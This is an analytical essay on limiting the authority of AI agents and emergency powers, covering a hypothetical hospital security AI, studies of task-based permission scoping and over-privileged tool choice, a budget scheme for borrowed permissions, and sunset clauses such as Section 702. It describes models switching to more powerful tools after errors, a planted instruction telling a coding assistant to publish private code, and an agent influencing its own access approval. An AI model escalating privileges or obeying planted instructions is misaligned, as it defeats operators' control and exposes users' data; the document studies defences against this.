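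If the hospital never issues the service a credential for another system, neither the model nor an intruder who takes it over can use one. CreepScope's one-step leases apply the same idea to permissions the service needs only briefly. Whether this also protects against the operator depends on who runs the other system. If the security department also runs email, it can give its service an account in two minutes.

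With separate approval keys, the equipment that controls the ward network accepts only commands with two digital signatures, one from each organisation. Apple and Google had similar outside control over exposure notification. The safeguard fails if the hospital can reset the equipment and install new keys, because it then effectively holds both.

Adding keyholders helps only up to a point. Suppose the hospital needs outside approval, and each of two keyholders would wrongly approve one bad request in ten and fail to answer one urgent request in ten. If both must approve, only 1 percent of bad requests get through, but 19 percent of urgent ones fail. If either can approve alone, 19 percent of bad requests get through and 1 percent of urgent ones fail. These figures hold only if the keyholders err independently. An attack that takes down the telephones would stop both from answering, and the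 same false report could mislead both.

The last two limits in the table are sometimes easy to remove. A hospital with a single-task model can replace it with a general one instead of retraining it. A technician with a spare cable might connect the infusion pumps in ten minutes, whereas a regional authority could have refused the connection for a week.

The hospital doesn't need the strongest limit everywhere. A switch is probably enough for disconnecting office computers, which is easy to reverse. It makes sense to require an outside key for ward machines, and to give the AI no account for staff email, because nobody can undo its reading of a message. The pumps can stay off the network as long as nurses can run them by hand.

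### Permissions computed for each task

Organisations rarely reset an employee's permissions for every job, because it would take too much time. An AI agent's job arrives as text, so software can read it and work out what access the agent needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system with three layers:

- a fixed ceiling on what each department's agents may hold
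- a small language model, the classifier, that reads the task and predicts which of 15 permissions it needs
- rules that remove dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database while sending requests to the web

An agent gets a permission only if all three layers allow it.

Noyan used 600 invented tasks from a fictional company with six departments, training the classifier on 500 and testing it on the other 100. Each of the 15 permissions counted for one to three points depending on its risk, and an agent with all of them held 31 points. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9 percent of those points, and adding the classifier raised the figure to 84.4 percent. That left an average of about 4.9 points per task, of which about half a point was unnecessary.

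The percentage makes the system look better than it is, though, because it also counts the removal of permissions that the agent needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100 percent. With the ceilings and the classifier in place, 23 percent of the test tasks lacked at least one necessary permission. Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use: fewer than 10 percent of tasks should lose a permission they need, and precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that are necessary, should be at least 0.90. None of the settings met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model that Noyan tried as the classifier, withheld necessary permissions in only 11 percent of tasks in the main comparison, but it gave unnecessary access in 42 percent of tasks, against 23 percent for the small model.

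The rules against dangerous pairs of permissions added nothing to the score while the classifier was working. Noyan then removed the classifier to see what would happen if an attacker got past it. In three departments, the rules cut 11.5 to 13.6 percent of the remaining risk points, but they also blocked 6 to 31 percent of legitimate tasks. The data department was affected most because its agents always had permission to read uploaded files, so a rule took away their web access even for jobs that involved no files. Noyan suggests applying the rules only when an agent tries to use both permissions in a pair, but has not tested this.

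The hospital's main worry is the stalled tasks. If a fifth of the service's jobs stop for lack of access, the hospital will probably go back to broad permissions. The classifier also relies on the task description, where an attacker can plant misleading text. Noyan's tasks were all legitimate, so the results don't show how often that would work. Like least privilege in general, the system doesn't limit which tasks the hospital assigns.

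### Charging agents for extra authority

An agent with several permissions that would do the job doesn't always choose the narrowest. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 544 scenarios, each offering three ordinary tools and three with wider powers. Any of the six tools could finish the job, but six of the 11 models chose unnecessarily powerful ones more than 30 percent of the time. The rate ranged from under 10 percent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9 percent for the small model Qwen3-8B. Newer models may do better.

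The ordinary tools sometimes returned temporary errors, which made the models' choices much worse. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but it switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. Ordinary tools fail most often during an attack, so wide permissions that do little harm in a quiet week may become dangerous in an emergency, when the operator has most reason to grant them.

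Parkinson and colleagues propose to make agents pay for authority, under a scheme they call elastic least privilege. An agent keeps a small baseline of permissions for free. It can borrow others for a limited time, up to a boundary that its owner sets, and it pays for them from a budget that refills. Its cost per minute is

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the power of one borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

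s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. An agent that has one of these three pays 1.5 times the basic price, and an agent that has two pays three times the basic price. The system will not grant the third at any price.

In the worked example, a coding assistant has to repair a program. Read access uses 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together use 12. If the assistant reads first, borrows write access later and returns both early, the job uses 93 units, compared with 240 if it borrows both for 20 minutes from the start. In a second job, a planted instruction tells the assistant to collect and publish its user's private code. The assistant borrows access to eight private repositories, which brings its use to 49.3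 units a minute, and its budget can't cover a ninth. The system refuses permission to publish because the assistant has already handled both untrusted text and private data. The numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the scheme's behaviour visible, so they illustrate the scheme but aren't evidence that it works.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of the idea in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, running the same 544 scenarios on eight models. In some runs, labels showed how powerful each tool was and gave it a cost from 1 to 10, but the model had no budget and could ignore the labels. The first call to each ordinary tool failed, while a second call always worked. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model the labels affected most.

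| What the model received | Chose a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to use least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels mostly delayed the choice of a powerful tool. The model tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and then chose the powerful one anyway. The instruction helped more, perhaps because it told the model to retry at the same level, but even with both the labels and the instruction, the model used a powerful tool in 39 percent of scenarios. Irrelevant labels, which gave the tools' response times, did not help any of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a powerful tool, but it usually stopped after three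 errors and reported the failure, so it finished only about 20 percent of the tasks without the labels or the instruction. Stopping like this is safe in ordinary office work but much less safe while a worm is spreading.

A budget that other software enforces would be a stronger limit than labels. Under the elastic scheme, the authority an agent borrows, measured as power multiplied by minutes, can't exceed its starting budget plus refills and any extra credit from the owner. With a budget of 600 and a refill of 5 a minute, an agent without extra credit could borrow at most 900 in an hour, enough to hold five write permissions throughout at the lowest rate. Nothing the agent does can raise this limit, but the owner can raise it by approving more credit.

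The scheme could also turn emergency access into permanent access. If an agent borrows the same permission in enough of its recent jobs, an audit proposes adding that permission to the baseline the agent can use without borrowing. If the hospital's service borrowed the pharmacy password almost daily during a month-long attack, the proposal might arrive just as the need ended. Parkinson and colleagues stress that frequent use doesn't prove that permanent access is safe, and they leave the decision to the owner.

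### Reach that no single permission shows

Suppose the hospital's service may enter the pharmacy system only after a second AI agent unlocks it, and that agent decides by reading incident reports the service writes. The service then supplies the evidence for its own access, but a reviewer who checks each permission separately would find nothing wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in a similar position to the second agent.

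Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to find such arrangements before anything goes wrong. It starts by drawing the organisation as a tree and measuring how far apart two resources are:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the level of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole organisation at level 0. F rises from 1 to 2 with sensitivity. In the hospital, two pharmacy databases might share a department at level 2, so d is F/32. The pharmacy and staff email share only the hospital, so d is F/2, which is 16 times the distance for equally sensitive resources.

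The next step is to draw an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can influence the second. There is an arrow if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided their permissions lie at least a chosen distance apart. An agent's effective reach consists of its own permissions and those of every agent it can get to by following arrows. The arrangement passes if it meets three conditions:

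- no agent's effective reach covers too great a distance
- the operator has authorised every arrow
- no chain of arrows lets an agent sway whoever approves its access, lets an approver steer the agent it approves, or joins areas that policy keeps apart

Parisel applies this to an invented company. Two pairs of agents fail, even though each agent's own reach is only about 0.22, against a limit of 0.5. A check on individual agents would have passed all four. This makes a good case that permission-by-permission review can miss combined reach, though nobody has yet shown how often this happens in real organisations. The method will raise some false alarms, because an arrow means only that influence is possible. It can also miss dangers, because it treats reading a file and deleting it as zero distance apart.

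The operator chooses the distance at which an arrow counts. In Parisel's example that threshold is 0.21875, and both failing pairs are at exactly that distance. If the company raised the threshold to 0.22, both warnings would disappear, even though every agent would keep all its permissions. Parisel wants the policy's owner to record the reason for the threshold. That record would help if someone outside the security department read it.

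### Controls in the operator's hands

All three designs protect the operator from its agents but do much less to protect anyone else from the operator. Noyan's system trusts the software that assigns tasks and issues credentials. The elastic scheme assumes that owners may make mistakes but mean well, and it does not address misuse by the people who choose the ceilings and prices. In Parisel's method, the operator supplies the map, the thresholds and the list of permitted influences. These assumptions are reasonable for a company worried about a hijacked agent, but mandate creep starts with the people these designs trust.

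International guidance has the same difficulty. In May 2026 AI developers, government safety institutes and academics met in Singapore to discuss research priorities and the management of AI agents. The guidance that followed endorses least privilege and calls for explicit authorisation of any wider access, which an agent shouldn't inherit from broad permissions granted at installation. This would stop the hospital's service from using an old administrator's password for a new job. But the guidance lets the organisation that deploys the agent set the authorisation steps, so a hospital can explicitly authorise wider access through its own head of security and comply in full.

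The guidance recognises that developers can't enforce least privilege alone, and it calls for equal scrutiny of the organisations that deploy agents. An explicit decision is also better than a silent one because it records who made it and when, so someone can question it later. But a hospital that wants to go further can be constrained only if an outside body holds at least one control, such as the regional authority's key.

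### General models and wider replacements

A model built for a single task is limited by its design. The small classifier in Noyan's test produces 15 scores, one for each permission, and can't write an email or search a file whatever instructions it gets. It scored 0.881 on a combined measure of accuracy, against 0.886 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a single-task model can do its task about as well as a general one.

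An operator may be able to add a job to a general model with one sentence, while a narrow model needs new examples and more training. That difference is shrinking. Noyan's classifier trained in about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and an AI model wrote the 600 example tasks, although an expert had to check the labels. The hospital would still need longer to add a job to its narrow detector than to a general model, because real examples of staff theft would be harder to get than invented office tasks.

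Noyan points out that a supplier can also update a general model without the customer's knowledge or consent, and that the update can alter how readily the model grants permissions. The small classifier stays the same until somebody retrains it.

The hospital may get around a limit without removing it, by buying a product that does more. Suppose the contract for its security service ends and the supplier offers a replacement that also scans email, looks for disloyal staff and responds to threats automatically, for the same price. The old service's instructions, switches and single-task model disappear with it. The board compares prices and features, and nobody asks it to approve reading email. Limits outside the product are more likely to survive, because the new product will have no account on the email system, no second key and no cable to the infusion pumps until somebody provides them,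 although the installer may ask for all three on the first day.

### When the override becomes routine

Hospitals have long used emergency overrides, and much of their experience is discouraging. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's patient records. Staff used the exceptions so often, and in so many places, that they could hardly count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports figures from Norway, which may come from the same logs. Staff there had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and about 45 percent of users had done so. Reviewing those 50,000 records at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours, or over two years of full-time work, and a log does little to deter staff who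 know that nobody could review it.

Routine overrides on electronic medicine cabinets can lead to fatal errors. In 2017 a doctor at Vanderbilt's hospital in Tennessee ordered the sedative Versed for a patient before a scan. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into the cabinet but didn't find Versed, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name. She used the override, which gave her access to many more drugs, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. The patient died after receiving it.

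Prosecutors called the override reckless. Vaught testified that nurses used overrides every day and that the hospital had told them to do so during delays caused by a system upgrade, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. Other nurses also testified that they could use overrides to get around those delays (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the hospital's medication safety officer told the court that the technical problems had ended weeks before the death (University of Florida, 2022). If all of this testimony was accurate, nurses kept using overrides routinely after the problems that led to the practice had ended.

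A single case can't show how common this is, but wider evidence is consistent with it. AORN's *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe* reports that a medication safety institute found staff too often treating overrides as routine. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on the cabinets, lists queues, poor training and confusion about the rules among the causes. These are problems with the normal process, so punishing staff for overriding it would not fix them.

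The proposed remedies apply fairly well to an AI service. The safety institute wants cabinets to require the first five letters of a drug's name, and one study in the review suggests tying each override to a medical reason. The hospital could require a technician to name the machine and the danger, and limit the override to that machine. AORN also advises managers to track how often staff use overrides. If the hospital's technicians use theirs twice a year, someone can examine both occasions properly, but nightly use would mean that either the normal limit is too tight or the override is too convenient, and the board would need to find out which.

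### When lifting a limit would save lives

A limit that nobody can lift prevents people from lifting it wrongly, but it also prevents them from lifting it when that would save patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year there is a 1 percent chance of an attack in which wider powers for the service would save ten lives. The permanent limit would then lead to an average of 0.1 additional deaths a year. Suppose also that, if there were a switch to lift the limit, there would be a 5 percent chance each year that somebody would use it wrongly and four patients would die as a result. The switch would then lead to an average of 0.2 additional deaths a year, so the permanent limit would be better.

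A key held by the regional authority may be better than either option. If the authority would refuse nine wrong requests in ten, deaths from wrong decisions would fall to 0.02 a year. Failing to answer one genuine emergency in ten would add 0.01, for a total of 0.03. But if the attack also disables communications and the authority misses eight emergencies in ten, the total rises to 0.1, and the key is no better than a limit nobody can lift. To prevent that, the hospital and the authority would need to rehearse lifting the limit at night, over a line that doesn't depend on the hospital's network.

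These sums may overstate the harm from a permanent limit, because it applies only to the service, and staff can still unplug ward machines that the service can't disconnect. Ten technicians, each taking two minutes per machine, would need 80 minutes to unplug 400 infected machines. That is far too slow against SQL Slammer but might be quick enough against an intruder working through the network by hand. Staff can also make mistakes when they unplug machines in a hurry, though a nurse at the bedside can see whether a monitor is in use.

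The case for a permanent limit is therefore strongest where the service's speed adds little. It is hard to think of an attack in which reading all staff email within minutes would save a patient, and even then the email team could search for the malicious message. But a few minutes' delay in disconnecting ward machines could let the infection reach intensive care. For disconnections, the hospital needs a limit that someone can lift in time, and it has to accept that people will sometimes lift it when they shouldn't.

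## Expiry dates, renewal votes and powers agreed in advance

After the hospital lifts a limit during an attack, somebody has to restore it, and the people who lifted it may see little reason to. A sunset clause avoids this problem by ending a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. Legislatures have attached such clauses to emergency laws for decades, and some of the powers ended on time while others lasted for a generation.

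### What an expiry date changes

An expiry date shifts the burden of winning a vote from a power's opponents to its supporters. Ending a permanent power, like ending a national emergency, usually takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress because of the president's veto (290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes). A power with an expiry date ends if Congress does nothing. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) points out that opponents then only have to block the renewal in one chamber. In the Senate, 41 members can usually do that because most bills need 60 votes to end debate.

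A majority can also use the expiry date to demand changes. Suppose the 2001 authorisation of force had come up for renewal, and Congress had renewed it with a ban on using it against Iran. The president would have had to accept the ban or lose the whole authority. An executive that expects to ask for renewal has a reason to use the power carefully and explain what it has done.

Lauenroth argues that an expiry date is harder to reinterpret than a purpose. In 2001 several legislators were reassured by the authorisation's narrow wording and by the thought that they could revise it later. Presidents have since invoked it nearly forty times. Neither it nor the 2002 authorisation for the Iraq war had an expiry date, and in 2020 the Trump administration cited the 2002 authorisation to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Lawyers could not have read a date as generously as these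 purposes. But Congress avoided voting on the war against Islamic State for years, and if the 2001 law had expired, it might have quickly renewed it unchanged.

Some sunset clauses lack most of these advantages. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* explains that some British clauses only trigger a review, while others let a minister extend a law by order. Under the "affirmative" procedure, both Houses of Parliament must approve the order. Under the "negative" procedure, it takes effect unless one House objects, so the power continues if Parliament does nothing, much as a service that acts unless stopped will proceed if a technician doesn't respond. The American president's yearly renewal of a national emergency is an even weaker check because nobody else has to agree.

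### Whether expiry dates entrench powers

Berman (2013) argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* that sunset clauses may do the opposite of what their supporters hope. A sunset clause helps a sweeping security bill pass because uneasy legislators accept it as temporary and expect to reconsider it in a calmer atmosphere. But when the law is due to expire, conditions have not changed as they assumed, and the president still dominates policy on terrorism. Congress renews the law, making permanent a mistake that might never have passed without the clause.

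This argument depends on how much an expiry clause helps a bill to pass and how often legislators renew the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sweeping bill has a 50 percent chance of passing as a permanent law, which nobody would later repeal, and a 90 percent chance with an expiry date. If Congress renews such laws nine times in ten, the power has an 81 percent chance of outlasting its first expiry date, which is worse than the 50 percent chance of a permanent law. If it renews them four times in ten, the chance is 36 percent, which is better. The break-even renewal rate is about 56 percent.

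Nobody has good figures for the first effect. Lauenroth objects that this kind of argument mistakes correlation for cause, since frightened legislators may pass broad laws with or without an expiry date. The 2001 authorisation supports that objection, because it had no expiry date and only one member of Congress voted against it. But a single near-unanimous vote is weak evidence about bills that barely pass, which are the ones where a sunset clause could change the outcome.

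There is more evidence on renewal, and it goes against the usual assumption that temporary laws never end. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, by the Israeli law professor Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, reports that most temporary laws in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, expired. Their share of all legislation rose from 3.49 percent in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. If Congress behaved the same way, an expiry date would probably do more good than harm.

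But the study covers temporary laws in general, and legislators can let a subsidy or a pilot scheme lapse more easily than a security power, because they risk being blamed for the next attack if they let a security power go. In 2003 the Knesset passed a temporary law, on security grounds, that kept most Palestinians from the occupied territories from living in Israel with their Israeli spouses. It kept renewing the law until July 2021, when the government lost a vote and the law lapsed. The Knesset passed a similar one the following March. Bar-Siman-Tov also found little connection between temporary laws and careful experiment, so even the laws that expired may have done so without anyone weighing their results.

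### How renewal became routine in Britain

In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Within days, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which the home secretary called "draconian". Ní Cheallacháin, in *The Normalisation of Emergency Powers*, studied 85 debates on counterterrorism powers in the House of Commons between 1973 and 2019. The main debate on the 1974 bill lasted six hours and drew 42 speeches. Debates on renewing the act lasted at most two hours and averaged 13 speeches. Of the 667 members who spoke in the 85 debates, about half spoke in only one, usually just after an attack, and a fifth spoke in four or more.

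Other renewals attracted even less interest. In 2003 the House of Lords debated whether to keep a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, and four members spoke, including the minister who wanted to keep it. In 2006 thirteen members of the Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects' movements. Ten years later a committee spent 32 minutes on whether to keep the orders' successor for another five years. One member, Richard Arkless, said he had expected to be told how well the measures had worked, but he was not.

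Short debates don't prove that Parliament was careless, since most members agreed with the powers. Ní Cheallacháin credits Parliament with stopping some new powers and improving the procedures for appeal. But no evidence could have settled whether the 1974 Act should continue. When violence fell, supporters took this as proof that the Act worked, while opponents took it as proof that the Act was no longer needed. Members also disagreed about whether the Act was supposed to end terrorism, contain it or condemn it.

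A review also led to a wider mandate. The Act at first covered only terrorism connected with Northern Ireland. In 1983 Lord Jellicoe, who had reviewed it for the government, concluded that it made "little sense" to have special powers against terrorism from one source only, and that the restriction made the law look anti-Irish. He recommended extending the powers to international terrorism. His point about equal treatment was fair, but the emergency that had justified the powers was the one in Northern Ireland. A permanent law replaced the Act in 2000, after 26 years of temporary provisions. The indefinite detention of foreigners lasted a much shorter time, but renewal votes did not end it. Parliament replaced it in 2005, only after Britain's highest court ruled that it breached human rights law.

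A hospital board could easily slip into the same habit. In the first month after the attack, every member reads the paper on the security service's wider powers. By the twelfth month, the paper is far down the agenda, and if there has been no further attack, the head of security can cite that as evidence that the powers are working.

### The long life of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American agencies compel American companies to help them collect the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. It had almost 350,000 targets a year. When a target writes to an American, the agencies get that message too, and the main dispute in Congress is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for such messages.

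The programme began in secret in October 2001, when President Bush authorised the National Security Agency to collect certain international communications without court orders. He did so because the September 11 attacks had created an extraordinary emergency. According to PCLOB, the government's privacy and civil liberties watchdog, each authorisation lasted only about 30 to 60 days, and each renewal included a finding that the emergency continued. That adds up to at least 30 findings by early 2007. The terms were short, but the same president made every finding, and most of Congress didn't know about them. Inspectors general from five agencies later judged that the programme had become less and less a temporary response to the attacks.

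*The New York Times* revealed part of the programme in December 2005. The administration then went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that supervises such work, and one judge approved the collection in January 2007. In May another judge insisted that the court, not the government, decide whether there was good reason to suspect each target. The government complained that this slowed it down, and Congress changed the law.

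| Authority | Planned length | What happened at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential order, October 2001 | 30 to 60 days | The president kept renewing it until 2007 |
| Protect America Act, August 2007 | 180 days | Expired in February 2008, after a two-week extension |
| Section 702, July 2008 | About four and a half years | Congress renewed it in December 2012 |
| 2012 renewal | Five years | Congress renewed it in January 2018, after a short extension |
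| 2018 renewal | About six years | Congress extended it by four months |
| April 2024 renewal | Two years | Congress passed two short extensions |
| Second short extension, April 2026 | About six weeks | Expired on 12 June 2026 |

The early history supports Berman. A six-month law passed quickly in a tense summer, and its successor lasted almost 18 years. Renewals also gave supporters a chance to widen the power. Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes how the 2024 renewal let agencies also collect information about drug trafficking and required more kinds of companies to help them. The same law restricted the power in other ways, such as banning the collection of messages that merely mention a target and tightening supervision of the FBI's searches. Congress made 56 changes in all, but by the next renewal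 supporters and critics could not agree on how to interpret the figures, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026).

Legislators had other gaps in their information in 2026. The watchdog that reported to them in April had only one member, a Republican, because President Trump had pushed for its three Democrats to resign in 2025 (Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) covers the report). Two senior senators asked the government to publish the surveillance court's latest order within 15 days, but it apparently had not done so by late June.

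In April Republican rebels defeated extensions of five years and of 18 months. On 29 April the House passed a longer renewal by 235 votes to 191, with the support of Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on its intelligence committee. The Senate would not accept it because it included an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. The next day Congress passed the second short extension, by 261 votes to 111 in the House (Michigan Public, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). The president then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Democratic leaders, including Himes, objected to Pulte's lack of relevant experience and to the missing privacy reforms (Jeffries, Clark and colleagues, *Statement from House Democratic Leadership and Ranking Members Himes and Raskin*, 2026). On 11 June the House voted down another extension, and the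 law lapsed the following night.

EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) called this the first lapse since 2008. The law had technically lapsed for a short time in 2024, when the Senate passed its renewal just after the midnight deadline, but in 2026 it remained expired. Congress had ended a major surveillance power without having to overcome a veto, as Lauenroth said a sunset clause would allow.

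### Why the collection continued

The surveillance continued after the statute expired. The court approves the government's procedures for up to a year at a time, in what is called a certification, and had last done so on 17 March 2026. A transition rule in the 2008 law keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in force until its own expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The government could therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027, which was 278 days after the statute expired.

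Companies can't use the lapse to withdraw. Yahoo tried in 2008, after the Protect America Act expired, and the court ordered it to comply. Congress later strengthened the rule. A company that refuses today risks fines of at least $250,000 a day, while one that complies keeps its protection from lawsuits, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026).

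A government can also benefit from this rule by planning ahead. The government has sought fresh directives shortly before the statute's expiry date, according to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, a law firm's briefing for communications companies. A certification approved the day before the statute expires would let the agencies continue surveillance for almost another year.

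One argument for letting collection continue is that agencies need time to move important targets to other authorities, and the court keeps its oversight in the meantime. The rule may also have helped the law to expire. According to Michigan Public (2026), the government says that over 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, and the law's supporters warned that surveillance would "go dark" on 12 June. The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, could tell members of Congress that this was false and that they need not vote out of fear. More of them would probably have voted to renew if collection had been about to stop at midnight.

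The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and supporters of Section 702 now want to renew it before the new members arrive in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Himes, who voted against renewal in June, wants it done before January because afterwards "it's going to be a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, and said he had never felt so close to winning them (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of early December, Congress appears not to have renewed the law.

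Himes's remark is good evidence that the expiry date gave reformers some bargaining power. But a member who votes on Section 702 as part of the defence bill is also voting on military pay, so the vote isn't the separate reconsideration that a sunset clause is meant to provide. If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a court order for each target after March, and good reason to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Even that is not quite certain, because days before the lapse two Republican committee chairs asked the secretary of state to have an executive order drafted, "if necessary", to fill the gap.

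An expiry date therefore has to end the operation as well as the statute. A short wind-down is reasonable, but it should run from the date the power ends. With a 30-day wind-down, the collection would have stopped on 12 July 2026, regardless of when the court had last approved it. Legislators also need to know beforehand what the agencies will fall back on if the power expires, because otherwise supporters can always claim that the alternative is no protection at all.

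### Rising majorities

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter renewal rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). Under his plan, a president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two, until the legislature could meet. A simple majority could then extend them for about two months. Another two months would require a 60 percent vote, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. He also wanted the opposition to have a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, which would help with the lack of information that British members complained about.

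Ackerman argues that nearly everyone supports emergency powers just after an attack, so a simple majority is easy to win then and for a long time afterwards. If each renewal requires a larger majority than the last, a minority that has begun to doubt the need for the powers can end them by voting against renewal. A president who knows this has a reason to use the powers in ways the opposition can accept.

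The April votes on Section 702 can only illustrate what the thresholds would mean in the House, because members were not voting under Ackerman's rules and might have voted differently if they had been. On 30 April, 261 of the 372 members who took part voted in favour.

| Vote | Share needed | Votes needed when 372 take part | Votes needed when every seat counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | More than 50% | 187 | 218 |
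| Second | 60% | 224 | 261 |
| Third | 70% | 261 | 305 |
| Fourth and later | 80% | 298 | 348 |

The 261 votes are just enough for the third vote if the threshold is a share of members voting. They are exactly 60 percent of all 435 seats, which is enough for the second vote but 44 short for the third. The 235 members who supported the longer renewal the day before were 55 percent of those voting, so that bill could have passed only at the first vote. The power would not have survived a fourth vote by either measure.

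The drafters therefore have to say which members count. South Africa's constitution, which has a milder version of the idea, requires the votes of 60 percent of all members of the National Assembly for every extension of a state of emergency after the first. Absent members then count against the extension, so a government can't win by holding the vote when its critics are away.

Rising majorities give a small group a great deal of power. If renewal requires 80 percent of all seats, 88 representatives could end emergency powers that the other 347 thought essential. They could also demand something unrelated in return for their votes, as the opponents of a digital currency did in April. This could be a serious fault in a crisis that lasts for years, such as a war or a slow epidemic. Ackerman accepts the risk because a legislature that needs a power for years can still debate it as a normal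 bill.

That answer is also the plan's weakest point. Britain's Parliament made its temporary powers permanent in 2000 with an ordinary law, which took a simple majority. A president could also let one emergency lapse and declare another on the same subject, which would reset the threshold to 50 percent. Presidents renewed export controls by declaring a series of new emergencies even without that incentive. To prevent this, a court would have to treat a similar power for a similar purpose as a renewal. And if the thresholds are only in a statute, a later majority in Congress can repeal them with the president's agreement.

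### Breaking the rule openly

Oren Gross, another law professor, doubts that any legal framework for emergencies can keep them separate from normal life. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003) he suggests leaving the law as it is. If officials believe that only an illegal act can prevent a disaster, they may decide to commit it, but they must say publicly what they have done. The public and its representatives can then approve the act by passing a law that protects the officials from liability, or let prosecutors, courts and voters punish them.

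This approach is attractive because it creates no power that could later be renewed. An official who wants to break the rule a second time has to take the risk again, and lawyers can't cite the first occasion as proof that the act was legal. The uncertainty should also discourage officials from acting when the danger is small. In 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, President Lincoln enlarged the army without waiting for Congress. He told Congress in July that he had acted "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify his measures. Congress approved his orders on the army and navy in August.

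Officials rarely behave like this. The surveillance programme of 2001 was the kind of measure Gross has in mind, but the government kept it secret for four years. When the newspaper exposed it, the administration said the programme had been legal all along. In 2008, Congress nevertheless gave immunity from lawsuits to the companies that had helped, in the same law that created Section 702. The government got approval afterwards without admitting that it had broken a rule, and the secret practice became the basis for a new law.

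The people who judge the act may also judge it badly. They know how things turned out, so they will tend to forgive an unnecessary act if the danger passed and punish a sensible one that failed. A frightened majority can also easily approve a measure whose burdens fall on a minority. Gross's plan probably works best for a single visible act by a person who can answer for it. It suits continuous surveillance much less well, because nobody outside sees the rule being broken.

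It fits an AI service badly for a related reason. Software has no career to lose and can't decide to accept punishment, so a service that can exceed its limits whenever its own assessment supports doing so has wider limits. A technician who unplugs a ward machine against the rules can explain the decision the next morning. A named person has to make any decision to let the service exceed a limit.

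### Defensive actions approved in advance

A vote is of little use in the first minute of an attack. Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's national cyber security agency, proposes in *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) that governments set thresholds in advance. Once an attack crosses them, companies could take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control. A company could revoke an AI agent's access, isolate it, suspend it or put it in a safe mode. For attacks from outside, a defensive agent might block connections or redirect traffic almost at once.

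Anything beyond the agreed list would need approval from a public authority. Entering an adversary's computers, or those of another country, would always require government authorisation. The American memorandum of August 2026 already requires written approval for each such operation, so Baldoni's plan mainly adds permission for actions on the defender's own side.

Agreeing powers in advance answers the argument about speed better than a general loosening of limits does. People can choose the actions in a calm week, when there is time to ask the wards what a disconnection would do, and the operator doesn't have to widen the AI's mandate in the middle of the night. Emergency doctors follow similar protocols. But this is only a proposal, and Baldoni gives no evidence from an operator that has tried it.

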